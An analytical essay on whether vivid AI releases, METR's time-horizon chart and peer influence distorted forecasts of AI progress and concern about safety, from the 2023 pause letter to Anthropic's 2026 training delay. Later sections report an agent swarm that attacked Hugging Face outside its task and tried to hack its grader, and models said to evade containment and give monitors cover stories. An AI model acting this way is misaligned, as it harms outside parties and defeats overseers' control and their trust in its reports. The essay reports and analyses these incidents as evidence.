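The updates could have come from overreaction to vivid experiences, from justified learning by people who had been too conservative, or from forecasters copying one another. The first two leave different patterns in the errors. Someone who raises a forecast from 20 to 40 has changed it too much if the result is 30 and too little if it is 60. Over many forecasts, when people overreact, results will tend to fall below the forecasts they raised and above the ones they lowered, while people who are too conservative will keep having to change their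 forecasts in the same direction.

Cotra raised her forecast too little in January, from just under 20 hours to 24. She later raised it too much, from 24 hours to more than 100. Taking 40 hours as the result, that was nearly three times as many doublings as she needed.

Lifland seems to have learned slowly at first. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median moved from 2060 to 2031 in five steps, all toward earlier dates. If each step had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been 1 in 16. He gave a good reason for the first step: he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He had also initially assumed that people who work on AI are biased toward short timelines, which may have made him too slow to change his mind.

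Neither he nor Kokotajlo seems to have reacted much to excitement alone. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, through the release of GPT-4 and the announcement of o3. He lengthened it in February 2025, just as short timelines were becoming fashionable. In January 2026, when programmers were calling Opus 4.5 AGI, neither forecaster shortened his timeline by more than a few months. They made their large changes in April, after METR had measured several of the new models and Anthropic's revenue had kept growing tenfold a year.

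Other people's views also seem to have influenced some forecasts. Lifland does not remember exactly why he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he thinks it was partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to repeated predictions by researchers they respected at AI companies that AI would soon automate those researchers' work.

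Following other people's opinions can be sensible, especially if they have seen unreleased models, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. In August, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three ways of forecasting the automated coder gave similar dates. However, he had supplied the assumptions for all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced those assumptions. One of the three used surveys of how much faster Anthropic's staff felt they worked, so it partly depended on hands-on impressions.

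FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked a larger group of forecasters and found that they often moved together. Only one shortened their timeline during 2025, but everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 shortened it. FutureSearch points out that people who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds next, because they should already have made any change they can predict.

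But these forecasters may have moved together without copying each other, since they could all read the same METR results and try the same models. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a better test because it includes people outside this small group. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among members of the public.

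Most panellists' answers changed by no more than one point, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. This looks more like modest learning than widespread excitement. However, no panellist answered the question in between, so the survey would have missed a fall in late 2025 followed by a recovery.

### The chart everyone had seen

A chart can be as vivid as a demonstration. METR's graph of time horizons has one point for each model and a line that climbs from seconds to hours, and people constantly share screenshots of it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Wiblin admits that he used to overstate how strongly the graph suggests that AI would soon run AI research.

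On an ordinary scale, a curve that doubles at a steady rate will seem to have just shot upward in any year, because the latest doubling always accounts for half of its height. A logarithmic scale avoids this, but the newest point can still impress readers so much that they overlook its margin of error, which was very large for Opus 4.6.

Witkin argues that the graph is too flawed to deserve its influence. None of the models in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Most of METR's suite came from a collection in which about a third of the tasks had public solutions, which models might have memorised. METR timed only about three people per task, mostly found through its staff's contacts, and paid them by the hour. On a few jobs from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders.

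A uniform error in the human times would not affect the growth rate, but Witkin replies that experts may save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true trend slower. Suppose an expert takes the same time as an outsider on a one-minute task, but one hour on a task that takes the outsider ten hours. The doubling time would then rise from 207 days to about 320, but horizons would still more than double every year. His conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the graph is therefore too strong, although he is right that METR's published margins of error leave out uncertainty in the human times.

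An experiment could test how much charts, hands-on use and other people's opinions each affect forecasts. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to use a new agent for a week, see METR's graph, read the same figures in a table, or hear only what well-known forecasters expect. Everyone would then predict the results of tests due a few months later. If those who used the agent changed their forecasts most and ended up less accurate than those who read the table, that would be evidence of overreaction. If they ended up more accurate, they would have learned something the figures left out. If hearing other people's opinions moved forecasts just as far without making them more accurate, contagion would be the better explanation for the change.

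## Whether vivid experience distorts concern about AI safety

The same releases led some people to announce AGI and others to call for a slowdown. But concern about safety depends both on what people expect AI to be able to do and on whether they think anyone will be able to control it, and an afternoon with a chatbot provides little evidence about control. If concern mainly follows striking experiences, it should rise after impressive releases and fall after disappointing ones, even when nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

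### The letter that followed GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

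The timing suggests that GPT-4 prompted the letter, and a footnote supports this. It cites two papers for the claim that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks": OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and the Microsoft paper about sparks of AGI, whose authors chose their own examples. But GPT-4 was a poor agent, and the signatories seem to have overrated it much as AutoGPT's enthusiasts did that spring.

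However, much of their argument did not depend on GPT-4. They cited several years of earlier research on AI risk, and complained that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control", which would have been a reason for concern even if GPT-4 had been somewhat worse. The new model may have influenced when people were willing to sign more than their reasons for signing.

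Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment (whether AI does what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to pausing for technical research. But the signatories also wanted new regulators, auditors and liability rules, which take years to establish and can be developed without experimenting on dangerous models.

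### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and began warning about AI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

Geoffrey Hinton became concerned about AI partly because of what he had seen it do. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes how impressed he was when Google's PaLM model explained why a joke was funny. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he also thought models like GPT-4 were starting to show common sense.

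His other reason was more theoretical. Many copies of a digital model can run at once and share what each one learns, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. On a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, Hinton said he had an "epiphany" that spring while thinking about how analog computers might save energy. He had long assumed that the brain worked better than computer models, but now suspected the reverse was true of digital ones.

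A joke is one success on one task, and people tend to infer too much from single successes. The argument about copying is stronger, because no number of disappointing conversations would refute it. But it concerns how capable AI could eventually become, not how soon. Hinton's claim that AI was already "very close" to human intelligence needed evidence about AI's level and progress, which neither the joke nor the copying argument could provide.

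According to TIME, Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that he signed the pause letter on 29 March. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denies having told the BBC he felt "lost" but describes a psychological struggle. For most of his career he had not thought about how people might misuse his research, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He now considered this "wrong and short-sighted".

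Bengio's account suggests that a lack of vivid experience can also distort concern. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but OpenAI had released a closely related model that March, so anyone following the research could have foreseen much of what ChatGPT would be able to do. Bengio understood the technology as well as almost anyone, yet he did not react strongly until he encountered ChatGPT itself. If he is right to be worried now, that experience corrected an earlier mistake.

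Bengio's considered argument also depends very little on ChatGPT. According to a summary of *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023), he thought superhuman abilities might be a few years away or decades away, and that even a small probability of catastrophe deserved serious attention. He wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

These accounts do not prove what changed either man's mind. People may remember an experience because it makes a good story, or adopt an argument after they are already worried. Other experts used the same models and stayed calm, and Bengio was partly trying to explain why researchers with similar knowledge and values disagreed so strongly.

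### Whether the public reacts to new models

One repeated measure of public concern is the share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem. That share barely rose during 2025, the year o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released.

The rise amounts to two people in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The question is also a poor measure of moderate worry, since someone uneasy about AI may still think that prices or crime matter more. Still, so small a rise suggests that new models did not cause widespread alarm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the public's rating of how important AI would be by 2040 also barely changed between summer 2025 and spring 2026, though people can consider AI important without fearing it.

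To find out whether using AI makes people more or less worried, researchers would have to give some people access at random and question everyone before and afterwards. Comparing existing users with non-users would not be enough. If users were calmer, experience might have reassured them, or the most worried people might have refused to try AI. Age, education and occupation could also influence both use and worry. Researchers should ask separately about lost jobs, misuse and loss of control, because using an excellent agent could make someone more worried about jobs without changing their mind about the other risks.

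The psychological evidence on vividness is mixed, but anecdotes seem to persuade people more than statistics do when a threat is severe. Disappointment can mislead people as much as excitement. After GPT-5's release, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that anyone the model had nudged towards their views might have misunderstood them. They argued that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did, and one unimpressive release was little evidence for that.

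### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. They made the request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) notes that it came shortly after a security incident at OpenAI.

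The signatories gave different kinds of reasons. Stephanie Chan wrote that AI's progress had surprised her "again and again", however often she updated her predictions, which suggests that her forecasts had been too low. Dawn Song cited two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Her evidence bears more directly on danger because it shows that agents can do something harmful.

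The incident at OpenAI is even more direct evidence. According to Amodei's September essay, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But the incident was documented and METR investigated it, so people could see why it mattered without being impressed by the agents.

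More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios, 24 November). Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

The sources described some personal reactions, such as researchers' shock at recent breakthroughs. They claimed that in tests, models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills also cited the Hugging Face attack, for which an unreleased model was responsible.

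The tests are the most important evidence in the report, but readers cannot examine them. They also cannot tell how many employees "many" means, because the most worried people are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter. The July statement has a definite number of signatures, but its request was much milder.

Laboratory staff have probably overestimated how much AI speeds up their work, which is a reason to be cautious about their impressions of its capability. It is a weaker reason to dismiss their reports about control, because a model that breaks out of a secure test environment has done so whether its users work two or 12 times as fast.

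OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The July incident supports Anthropic's point, since the model involved was not yet available to the public.

### Why Amodei delayed a model

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face incident, and the other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's later assessment suggests he was probably right about his own company, although METR dated the change to October 2025. The evidence that this was true of the whole industry was weaker.

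He also combined the two reasons into a forecast. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This kind of misbehaviour had already happened on a small scale, but the dates depended on his estimate of the trend.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would have to copy to steal it. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one caused the delay. He says Anthropic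 delayed because it had decided its existing standards were too low for the next generation of models.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a convenient gap between training runs. Karpf (2026) had given an earlier reason for suspicion in September, pointing out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A company's self-interest is a good reason to want outside checks, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

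Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, since the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because six weeks may be a large sacrifice for Anthropic, and long enough to improve its security, without making much difference to when AI becomes dangerous.

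Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI was taking over research, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

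### The cost of false alarms

People may stop listening if dramatic warnings don't come true. In 2023, the pause letter's signatories said that the time to limit AI's growth "is now", but the leading models' time horizons then hardly increased for a year. Someone who remembers that could easily dismiss the warnings of 2026, even though the evidence for them is much better.

Alarm can also lead to poorly targeted rules. A permanent limit based on GPT-4's abilities would now cover almost every model worth using, including many that pose little danger. Excessive caution can itself do harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of people resisting self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

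A warning can be justified even when the disaster probably won't happen. If disasters that merit a warning each have a 10% chance of happening, about nine in ten well-founded warnings will be followed by nothing. A quiet year after a warning therefore doesn't show that the warning was a mistake, but to the public it looks the same as a false alarm.

People who warn of a danger can reduce this problem by specifying what would prove them wrong. Amodei's forecast about the swarm has a time limit, so by September 2027 observers should be able to check whether agents have the abilities he feared, even if nobody has used them to cause harm. The pause letter included no comparable test.

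### The cost of waiting

The case for acting early is that institutions move much more slowly than AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Measuring the trend is also slow, and by the time it is clear, it may be too late to prepare.

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous in some respect after four more doublings of the time horizon, and that a safeguard takes 18 months to build. Horizons might be doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, or every 6.8 months, the average from 2019 to 2025. METR's estimates for single models have been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. With that much uncertainty, the ranges for the two growth rates would overlap for about 15 months.

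| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Danger arrives | in 14 months | in 27 months |
| Safeguard started now | 4 months late | 9 months early |
| Safeguard started after 15 months of measuring | 19 months late | 6 months late |

Waiting to build a safeguard makes it late even if progress is slow. Data from several models would shorten the wait, though METR has had to replace its tasks, which makes the trend harder to follow. Nobody knows how many doublings away a particular danger is. The risk of being late has to be weighed against the cost of building a safeguard that turns out to be useless.

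Kapoor and colleagues offer a different reason not to panic. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced.

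They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to making it the main defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to get better at withstanding attacks and mistakes.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument works better for AI's benefits than for some of its dangers. A hospital has to reorganise its work before it gains much from AI, but Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents to be attacked by them. Kapoor and colleagues could rightly reply that the damage from an attack depends on how well organisations have prepared, but if organisations change slowly, they have reason to start preparing early.

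### Which decisions depend on the trend

A precaution can be sensible even if the person who proposes it is wrong about how fast AI is improving. Suppose better security costs a company $100 million and would prevent a theft that does $5 billion of harm. The security is worth buying if the chance of the theft is more than 2%. An analyst who expects rapid progress might put the chance at 30%, and one who expects slow progress might put it at 10%. Both should want the security, since both estimates are well above 2%.

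If the same protection cost $1 billion, it would be worth buying only if the chance were more than 20%, and the two analysts would reach opposite conclusions. Estimates of the trend therefore matter most for expensive precautions, such as stopping all training for a year. Reporting incidents, protecting model weights and giving outside evaluators access are fairly cheap compared with the harm they might prevent, and would be useful at almost any speed of progress.

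Amodei suggests a 60-to-90-day waiting period as a starting point for legislation. In that time, horizons would complete less than half a doubling if they doubled every 6.8 months, but more than half if they doubled every 3.6 months. How long the United States can slow down without falling behind also depends on how quickly Chinese laboratories are catching up.

Some of the largest disagreements are about how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that with the right choices it can become very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei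 and Lifland could agree on every point of METR's graph and still disagree about this, because the graph does not measure how hard the safety work is.
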